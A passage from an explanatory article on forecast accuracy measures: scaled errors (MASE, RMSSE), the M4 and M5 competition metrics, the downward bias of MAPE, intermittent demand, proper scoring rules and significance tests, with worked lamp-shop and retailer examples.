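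Both summaries are little affected by extreme cases, so they can miss large errors. If the shop had forecast 9 lamps in month 4 instead of 90, the median symmetric accuracy would have been the same. The bias figure also conflicts with the shop's total forecast, which was 5 per cent too low, because the two months the shop underestimated were its best two.

### Comparing errors with a naive forecast

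Another way to remove the units is to divide by the error of a simple method. Armstrong and Collopy proposed the relative absolute error, which divides the model's absolute error by that of the random walk, which repeats the last observed value. If the model forecasts 120, the random walk forecasts 105 and the outcome is 115, the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5.

The relative absolute error divides a forecast's absolute error by that of a naive forecast $r$. This weights each absolute error by $1/|y - r|$, where $y$ is the outcome, so outcomes close to $r$ count most. If the outcome can fall arbitrarily close to $r$, as continuous quantities usually can, every forecast other than $r$ has an infinite expected score. The naive forecast always scores exactly 1, so it is the optimal point forecast, however much the forecaster knows.

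Armstrong and Collopy knew that the ratio can become extremely large, so they replaced ratios below 0.01 or above 10 with those limits and took the geometric mean. The geometric mean solves this problem even without the limits. The logarithm of the ratio is $\ln|x - y| - \ln|r - y|$, and the second term is the same for every model, so the naive forecast doesn't affect the ranking. But without the lower limit, a single perfect forecast makes the whole average zero.

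*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed scaled errors instead. They also use a naive forecast, but take its errors from the past data on which the analyst fitted the model. With $T$ past observations $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and $h$ test cases, the mean absolute scaled error is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum |x_i - y_i|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Its squared counterpart, the root mean squared scaled error, is

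$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}/D}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error over the $h$ test cases and $D$ is the average squared change from one past observation to the next.

Suppose the lamp shop sold 60, 80, 40, 120, 80 and 60 lamps in the six months before its test period. The absolute changes from month to month average 40 lamps, and their squares average 2,080. The shop's forecasts for the test period had an MAE of 29 and an MSE of 1,085, so the MASE is 29/40 = 0.725 and the RMSSE is √(1,085/2,080) = 0.72.

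The divisor of 40 was fixed before the first forecast, so MASE rewards forecasting the median, as absolute error does. RMSSE rewards forecasting the mean, with one qualification below. If the analyst had scaled the errors by the changes in sales during the test period, the divisor would have depended on the outcomes, as it does in MAPE, and the best forecast would have changed.

Scaled errors can also be used on data where other measures fail. Of the measures Hyndman and Koehler calculated, only MASE could be used on all three of their series. Two of the series contain zeros, and the third repeats a value in consecutive periods, which makes the naive forecast perfect and relative errors infinite. MASE fails only when all the past values are the same.

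In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) finds that MASE meets the requirements of the Diebold-Mariano test, the standard test of whether two methods are equally accurate, and that various other criteria do not. The test compares the average difference between the two methods' penalties with its standard error, and it requires penalties whose averages behave regularly in large samples.

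MASE divides a model's average absolute error by the naive forecast's average one-step error on past data, so a value below 1 does not prove that the model beats the naive forecast at the task in question. A forecast for twelve months ahead may score 2 and still be the best available.

Davydenko and Fildes raise two further objections. First, products with very stable past sales have a tiny divisor, so they can dominate the average if their sales later become erratic. Second, the arithmetic mean of such ratios favors the benchmark. If a model has half the naive method's error on one product and twice its error on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their mean is 1.25, so the model appears worse, even though its relative gain on one product equals its relative loss on the other. They prefer a weighted geometric mean of relative MAEs, which would be 1 here if both products had equal weight.

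The square root in RMSSE affects which forecast the measure rewards. Analysts normally take the root for each product and then average across products. If each product has only one test period, the root of the squared error is the absolute error, so the measure rewards the median. With more test periods, the best forecast moves towards the mean. For the product that sells 10 units in 30 per cent of periods, the mean is 3, and the best constant forecast under RMSSE is 0 with one test period and about 2.9 with 28.

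### The measures of the M4 and M5 competitions

The M4 competition of 2018, a successor to the M-competition with 100,000 series, combined sMAPE and MASE in an overall weighted average (OWA):

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{naive}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{naive}}}\right)$$

The naive method here repeats the last value after adjusting for the season. A method with 80 per cent of the naive method's sMAPE and 90 per cent of its MASE has an OWA of 0.85.

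For roughly log-normal data, both halves of OWA reward the median, so combining them does not pull forecasts toward two very different values. OWA can still rank close competitors differently than MASE alone does. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Häußer (2026) used part of the M4 data to test a neural network in which only the last layer is trained. On the quarterly series, the network came second by MASE and third by OWA.

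According to Häußer, the organisers left out products with low or intermittent sales, and where a series had values below 10 they added a constant to raise its minimum to 10. This keeps sMAPE's denominators from being too small, but it changes what the percentages mean. Suppose a series has a minimum of −40, so the organisers add 50. Before the shift, a forecast of 15 for an outcome of 5 has an sMAPE of 100 per cent. After it, the forecast is 65, the outcome is 55 and the sMAPE is 17 per cent. MASE does not change, since it uses only differences.

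The M5 competition of 2020 used daily sales of Walmart products, which are often zero. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate that about seven out of eight M5 series have no sales on at least a fifth of days, even after excluding runs of zeros longer than two weeks. The organisers used RMSSE, weighted by each series' recent sales in dollars, because absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero. The 28-day test period was long enough that the forecast RMSSE rewards stayed close to the mean.

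### When most outcomes are zero

The organisers' concern applies to every measure that rewards the median. Nie and colleagues give the example of a product that sells nothing in 90 per cent of periods and 100 units in the rest, so its mean sales are 10 and its median sales are 0. A forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 10, while a forecast of 10 has one of 18. A model that always forecasts 0 therefore scores better on MAE, weighted MAPE or MASE than one that always forecasts the mean.

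Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) encountered this problem with daily records from US rain gauges in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They gave Chronos, a family of foundation models, 512 days of rainfall and scored its median forecasts for the next 64 days. About 73 per cent of the days were dry. A forecast of no rain on any day and a Chronos model with 46 million parameters had the same mean MASE, 0.6398.

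The model may well assign higher probabilities of rain to days that are more likely to be wet. But its median forecast stays at zero until the probability of rain passes one half, so this rarely affects its MASE. When Yang and colleagues compared their smallest model, with 20 million parameters, to versions with up to 709 million, MASE was identical on at least 97 per cent of the test windows. A reader who saw only the MASE of 0.64 might also conclude that the model forecasts rain a third better than the naive method, even though always forecasting zero rain scores equally well.

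Yang and colleagues also calculated a weighted quantile loss, which averages the pinball loss over nine quantiles and divides by total rainfall. Although this loss scores more of the distribution, it differed between model sizes only in the third decimal place. Yang and colleagues recommend quoting a measure only after checking that it changes when the model does.

Nie and colleagues at the retailer JD.com measured how far off a median forecast can be on M5 sales. They scored two reference forecasts, the mean of demand and the median. They then extracted both a mean and a median from the same predictions of Chronos-Bolt, a frozen foundation model. Bias is the total forecast minus total sales, as a share of total sales.

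| Forecast | Weighted MAPE | Bias, all products | Bias, products with many zeros | Bias, highly variable products | Unevenness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mean | 73.8% | +4% | +3% | +2% | 0.036 |
| Reference median | 66.8% | −35% | −46% | −94% | 0.695 |
| Chronos-Bolt, mean | 70.3% | +1% | −12% | −33% | 0.381 |
| Chronos-Bolt, median | 67.2% | −19% | −49% | −85% | 0.789 |

The last column combines the differences between each product group's bias and the overall bias into one number. The reference median has the best weighted MAPE in the table, but a retailer that used the median to set its orders would buy about a third too little overall and almost none of its most variable products.

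These bias figures take the mean as the target, so a median forecast was bound to look biased on skewed sales. The useful finding is the size of the gap. For Chronos-Bolt, the gap does not come from a difference in information, because both forecasts come from the same predictions. Some of the shortfall in its median comes from the negative values that made up about 5 per cent of its median forecasts, since sales cannot be negative.

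Classical methods for intermittent demand do badly under weighted MAPE for the same reason. Croston's method and three related methods scored between 72.5 and 73.9 per cent, much worse than the reference median, although their total forecasts were only 3 to 9 per cent too high.

### The measures compared

The third column gives the best forecast for the lamp, whose mean is 96 and median is 80. The fourth describes the penalty for a positive forecast when the outcome is zero. "Scale-free" here means the measure stays the same when the units change.

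| Measure | Forecast it rewards | For the lamp | When the outcome is zero | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Median | 80 | Finite | No |
| MSE, RMSE | Mean | 96 | Finite | No |
| MAPE | Median of order −1 | 60 | Infinite | Yes |
| sMAPE | No familiar functional; the median for log-normal data | 80 | 200%, whatever the forecast | Yes |
| Relative error (divided by the forecast) | Median of order 1 | 120 | 100%, whatever the forecast | Yes |
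| Weighted MAPE | Median, if the total covers many cases | 80 | Finite, unless all outcomes are zero | Yes |
| Squared log ratio | Geometric mean | 78.6 | Infinite | Yes |
| Squared log ratio after adding 1 | Geometric mean of $Y + 1$, minus 1 | 78.8 | Finite | No |
| Absolute log ratio | Median | 80 | Infinite | Yes |
| MASE | Median | 80 | Finite | Yes |
| RMSSE | Mean, if each test period is long | 96 | Finite | Yes |
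| QLIKE | Mean | 96 | Infinite | Yes |

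## When percentage errors are justified, and how to set up a fair comparison

Some costs are proportional to the percentage error. Suppose a government pays each town 100 dollars per head, based on a forecast of its population. If the forecast is 10 per cent too low, the town gets 90 dollars for each actual resident, and if it is 10 per cent too high, the town gets 110. The gap per resident, in dollars, equals the absolute percentage error. If the government wants this gap to be small on average across towns, it should grade its forecasters by MAPE, and the right forecast is then the median of order −1, even if it looks low. If it wants the gap to be small on average across residents, it should use weighted MAPE, which gives larger towns more weight.

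Fissler and colleagues recommend ranking models by the user's own loss whenever it is known. Their example is a windmill owner who sells electricity in advance and faces explicit costs for delivering too much or too little.

People can also describe a loss as relative when MAPE does not fit it. The lamp shop loses 4 dollars for each missing lamp, whether it sells 40 that month or 300. Another user may think that forecasting half the outcome is as bad as forecasting twice the outcome, in which case a log ratio is appropriate. Tofallis considers relative accuracy particularly relevant when the scatter of the data grows with their size. That is a good reason to use a relative measure, but the squared log ratio and QLIKE are also relative, and neither pulls forecasts down as far as MAPE does.

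### Areas of very different size

A statistical office that estimates the population of every county has to compare errors for places with a hundred residents and places with a hundred thousand. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, which grew out of work at the US Census Bureau, rejects RMSE for this purpose because it suits only data whose errors have about the same spread everywhere. He proposes losses of the form

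$$|x - y|^p\, y^q, \qquad q < 0$$

with $p + q$ above zero, so that the same percentage error counts for more in a larger area. MAPE has $p = 1$ and $q = -1$, which add up to zero, so a 2 per cent error counts the same everywhere. Coleman's preferred default, the Webster–Saint-Laguë rule, comes from a method of allocating seats in parliaments and has $p = 2$ and $q = -1$. He compares the two on six invented areas:

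| Population | Error in scenario 1 | Error in scenario 2 | Error in scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 850 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| **MAPE** | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.97% |
| **Webster–Saint-Laguë** | 11.1 | 2.9 | 18.2 |

The two measures rank the scenarios in opposite orders. Scenario 2 halves the error in every area except the smallest, but MAPE ranks it last because of eight extra people in an area of 100. Scenario 3 has the lowest MAPE but the most people miscounted, 4,124 compared with 1,670 in scenario 2.

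The disagreement here is about how much weight a small area deserves. MAPE's bias toward low forecasts does not explain it, because with errors of about 2 per cent the MAPE-optimal forecast is less than a tenth of a per cent below the mean. An office with the same duty to every municipality could defend MAPE's ranking, while one that distributes money by population probably could not. Coleman accepts that an organisation may adopt a measure as a convention if it works well in most cases, and notes that many use MAPE in this way.

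Coleman prefers to estimate $p$ and $q$ from the judgments of an impartial decision-maker, who sees pairs of numbers, an error and a true population, and rates how acceptable each pair is from 0 to 100 per cent. A regression on these ratings then estimates the parameters. Coleman warns that a forecaster who sets them himself can easily make his own forecasts look better than his competitors'.

Like MAPE, his losses have the weakness of dividing by the outcome. By Gneiting's weighting theorem, the best forecast under the Webster–Saint-Laguë rule is the harmonic mean, $1/\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$. For the lamp, the harmonic mean is 68, while the mean is 96. The difference doesn't matter in practice for county populations, but it would for sales. An analyst can avoid the problem by dividing by a size known in advance, such as the last census count or last year's sales. As with scaled errors, this gives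 each area a weight suited to its size without changing the best forecast.

### Percentages for managers

Managers and other practitioners tend to prefer measures that are easy to communicate, and *Error measures* concedes that a percentage is easier to understand than a MASE. Kourentzes, in conference slides on error metrics, wants a metric that non-statisticians can interpret easily *and correctly*, and considers MAPE misleading by that standard. The model that missed by 5 lamps every month had a MAPE of 54.5 per cent because of one month with a single sale. A manager who saw only that figure would think the forecasts were usually off by half.

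It is reasonable to want a percentage, but measures other than MAPE can provide one, such as weighted MAPE or a skill score. A skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces the penalty of a simple benchmark, and it works with any score. Among the models of workers' compensation claims that Fissler and colleagues compared, the best had a penalty about 31 per cent lower than that of predicting the same amount for every claim. A firm can also choose its model by squared error and still include the MAPE in its monthly report, as long as bonuses don't depend on it.

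### Steady quantities

MAPE's bias is negligible when outcomes vary little around their forecasts, as with the electricity load of a large region. An analyst can check this by estimating $\sigma$ from past cases as the standard deviation of $\ln(y/x)$, the log of outcome over forecast. The lamp shop's five months give a $\sigma$ of about 0.37. By the ratio $e^{-1.5\sigma^2}$, the MAPE optimum is then roughly 19 per cent below the mean, which is too much to ignore. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 or less, MAPE, a log ratio and a scaled error are practically interchangeable, and the analyst may as well use the one her readers know.

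Cerqueira (2025), in *ModelRadar*, claims more broadly that there is no consensus on the best metric, but that with a large enough sample most metrics rank the same model first. This agreement is plausible only when the models share a target. In the comparison of the constants 9, 10 and 11, the lowest constant had the best MAPE more reliably when the sample was larger.

### Starting from the decision

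Outside these cases, the theory suggests starting with the decision and working back to the score.

| Decision | Number it needs | Consistent score |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets, total orders, forecasts that must add up | Mean | Squared error; QLIKE or RMSSE for products of very different size |
| Stock level, where a shortage and a surplus cost different amounts | Quantile | Pinball loss |
| A figure that is as likely to be too high as too low | Median | Absolute error, MASE |
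| A loss that is truly proportional to the percentage error | Median of order −1 | MAPE |

Several scores may be consistent for the same number. Fissler and colleagues suggest choosing among them by the values they allow, how they respond to a change of units, and how quickly they detect a real difference between models. Their simulations suggest that a score derived from the likelihood of a realistic distribution detects differences fastest. Similarly, Gneiting notes that Patton and Sheppard recommended QLIKE over squared error for volatility forecasts because tests based on it are more powerful.

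Announcing the target or the score in advance, as Gneiting and Patton advise, also stops the analyst from looking at the results and then picking the measure that favours a preferred model.

Fildes and Goodwin advise organisations to use several measures of accuracy. Gneiting agrees, provided they are all consistent for the same target. A firm that needs the mean can sensibly pair RMSE with QLIKE but not with MAPE, because no single forecast can be best under both RMSE and MAPE unless the outcome is nearly certain.

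### A separate forecast for each score

Gneiting says that if the scores have different targets, forecasters should be allowed to submit a different number for each score. Kolassa's (2020) invited commentary, *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, applied the same reasoning to the M4 competition, which took one point forecast for each future value and graded it by both sMAPE and MASE. Kolassa argues that a forecaster should begin with a predictive distribution and summarise it differently for each measure.

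A benchmark can automatically submit the best point forecast for each error measure. LiveHouse-TS does this only in part, because it submits the median for MAPE, and the median does not minimize expected MAPE. For a log-normal quantity with $\sigma = 0.5$, the median is 28 per cent above the MAPE optimum.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, cite Kolassa for a different practice, which is to report four measures for each model because rankings depend on the measure. Readers can then see that the rankings disagree, but not how much of the disagreement comes from scoring a forecast with a measure that rewards estimating a different quantity from the one the forecast was meant to estimate.

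Making a separate forecast for each error measure can look like gaming, and a firm can only order one quantity. But if nobody would use the forecast that is optimal for MAPE, it is better to drop MAPE.

### Collecting whole distributions

A forecaster who submits a whole distribution does not have to choose a single number. The distribution is usually a set of simulated outcomes, such as 1,000 possible values of next month's sales. The user can take their average for a budget and the 800th smallest value for a stock level at the 80 per cent quantile. If she needs the forecast that minimises expected MAPE, she weights each value by its reciprocal and finds the weighted median. The grader scores the distribution itself with a proper scoring rule such as the CRPS.

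*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* argues that forecasters should aim for good predictive distributions and treat point forecasts as by-products. It acknowledges that proper scoring rules are unintuitive, so a firm that adopts one will probably still need a simpler measure to report to its managers.

Several quantiles are easier to collect than a full distribution, but they can miss the tail. Averaging the nine quantiles from 10 to 90 per cent is a common way to approximate the mean. For the log-normal product with a median of 100 and $\sigma = 0.8$, that average is 120, while the true mean is 138. A user who needs the mean of a skewed quantity should ask for it directly or ask for more extreme quantiles.

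A forecast can also have an accurate mean but a poor distribution. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, forecast weekly cases of influenza-like illness in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead for four seasons. A model called glarma had the lowest RMSE, 5,558 cases against 6,527 for a naive method based on the same calendar week in earlier years. But glarma also had the worst Dawid–Sebastiani score of the five methods, because its distributions were far too wide. The naive method had the best score. Four seasons are too few to settle which method is better, but a health service planning for a bad winter would want to see both scores. Held and Meyer recommend computing several proper scores, and note that MAPE, which is common in influenza forecasting, has a "rather exotic" target.

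### Reporting bias beside accuracy

The simplest way to catch a model that wins by forecasting low is to report its mean error (forecast minus outcome) next to its accuracy. *Error measures* also describes a tracking signal, the sum of the errors divided by the MAE. As a rule of thumb, a signal that stays outside −4 to 4 is evidence of bias.

The signal for the lamp shop's original forecasts is −25/29, or about −0.9. Cutting every forecast by a fifth, which improved the MAPE, moves the signal to −119/27, or about −4.4. That is close to −5, the lowest possible value for five months of data.

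Bias alone is not a reason to reject a model. In the alternating-demand example from *Error measures*, the constant forecast of 11 is unbiased, but a forecast that follows the pattern and is always half a unit too low has half the MAE of the constant forecast. The biased forecast is more useful, and adding half a unit corrects it. The check for bias must also suit the target, since even a perfect median forecast looks biased when sales are skewed. For a quantile, the analyst counts how often the outcome was at or below the forecast and compares that share with the intended level.

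### Testing whether a difference exceeds noise

Suppose $d_i$ is the difference between two models' penalties in case $i$. If the cases are independent, a paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. For the lamp shop, cutting the forecasts by a fifth raised the MSE by 553. The standard error of that increase is 593, so $t$ is only 0.93, when it would have to exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the 5 per cent level with five months. The fall in MAPE has a $t$ of 0.90. Five months therefore cannot show that the cut helped or hurt under either measure.

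Forecasts made one after another are rarely independent. If a model forecasts three months ahead, a sudden fall in demand spoils several forecasts in a row, so the ordinary standard error is too small. To correct for this, Diebold and Mariano (1995) add the covariances between nearby differences to the variance. Held and Meyer recommend the Diebold-Mariano test for sequential forecasts, and a paired t-test or a permutation test for independent ones.

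Benchmarks that cover hundreds of series often use rank tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared thirteen methods on data published after the release of every pretrained model they tested. They ranked the methods on each series, averaged the ranks, and used the Friedman test to check whether the averages differed by more than chance. They avoided the Diebold–Mariano test because it compares errors over time within one series, and they wanted to know which method does better across many. They also avoided t-tests because MASE values are strongly skewed across series. In their electricity data, one near-constant series out of 47 raised the mean MASE of two neural networks to around a million, but removing it did not change the conclusion from the ranks. On exchange rates, the Friedman test found no significant difference among the thirteen methods, one of which simply repeats past values.

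Rank tests average ranks, which discards the size of each difference. If model A saves a shop 1 dollar compared with model B on each of nine products but loses it 20 dollars on the tenth, A has the better average rank even though the shop is 11 dollars worse off. When costs add up across products, the analyst should test the average cost and deal with degenerate series separately, for example by excluding them under a rule fixed in advance. Neither approach removes the dependence between series. All of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's forecasts start on 1 January 2026, so either test would treat an event that affected many series at once as many separate pieces of evidence.

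### A purchasing decision worked through

A retailer ships 400 products in the same kind of box and orders a month's boxes in advance. If it orders too few, each missing box costs an extra 1 dollar to buy at the last minute. If it orders too many, each surplus box costs 1 dollar to store. Since the two costs are equal, the best order is the median of total sales. Sales of the 400 products are independent, so the distribution of their total is nearly symmetric, and its median is close to its mean, which is the sum of the products' mean sales. The retailer therefore needs a forecast of each product's mean sales.

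Sales average 100 units per product and are log-normal with $\sigma = 1$ across products. Models A and B are the same as in the comparison of rankings. A forecasts the mean with $\sigma = 0.5$, and B forecasts the MAPE optimum with $\sigma = 0.6$. The table gives expected values for A, B, and B multiplied by 1.716 to correct its total.

| Forecasts | Boxes ordered | MAPE | Weighted MAPE | RMSE | Extra cost per month |
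|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40,000 | 50% | 39% | 78 | 1,240 dollars |
| Model B | 23,310 | 45% | 51% | 107 | 16,690 dollars |
| Model B × 1.716 | 40,000 | 67% | 47% | 91 | 1,450 dollars |

The retailer would choose model B if it used MAPE, and would run short by almost 17,000 boxes a month. It would choose model A if it used MSE or its square root, and A's extra cost is less than a tenth of B's. Nearly all of B's extra cost arises because its forecasts are too low overall. Correcting this brings the cost close to A's but raises the MAPE from 45 to 67 per cent, so a team graded by MAPE would have a reason not to make the correction.

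Weighted MAPE and the squared log ratio would also have ranked A ahead of B. But they do not target the mean, so the retailer could still order too few boxes if it used them to tune A. Under either measure, A's median forecasts score better than its mean forecasts. Ordering the sum of those medians would leave the retailer about 4,700 boxes short and cost it 4,700 dollars a month instead of 1,240.
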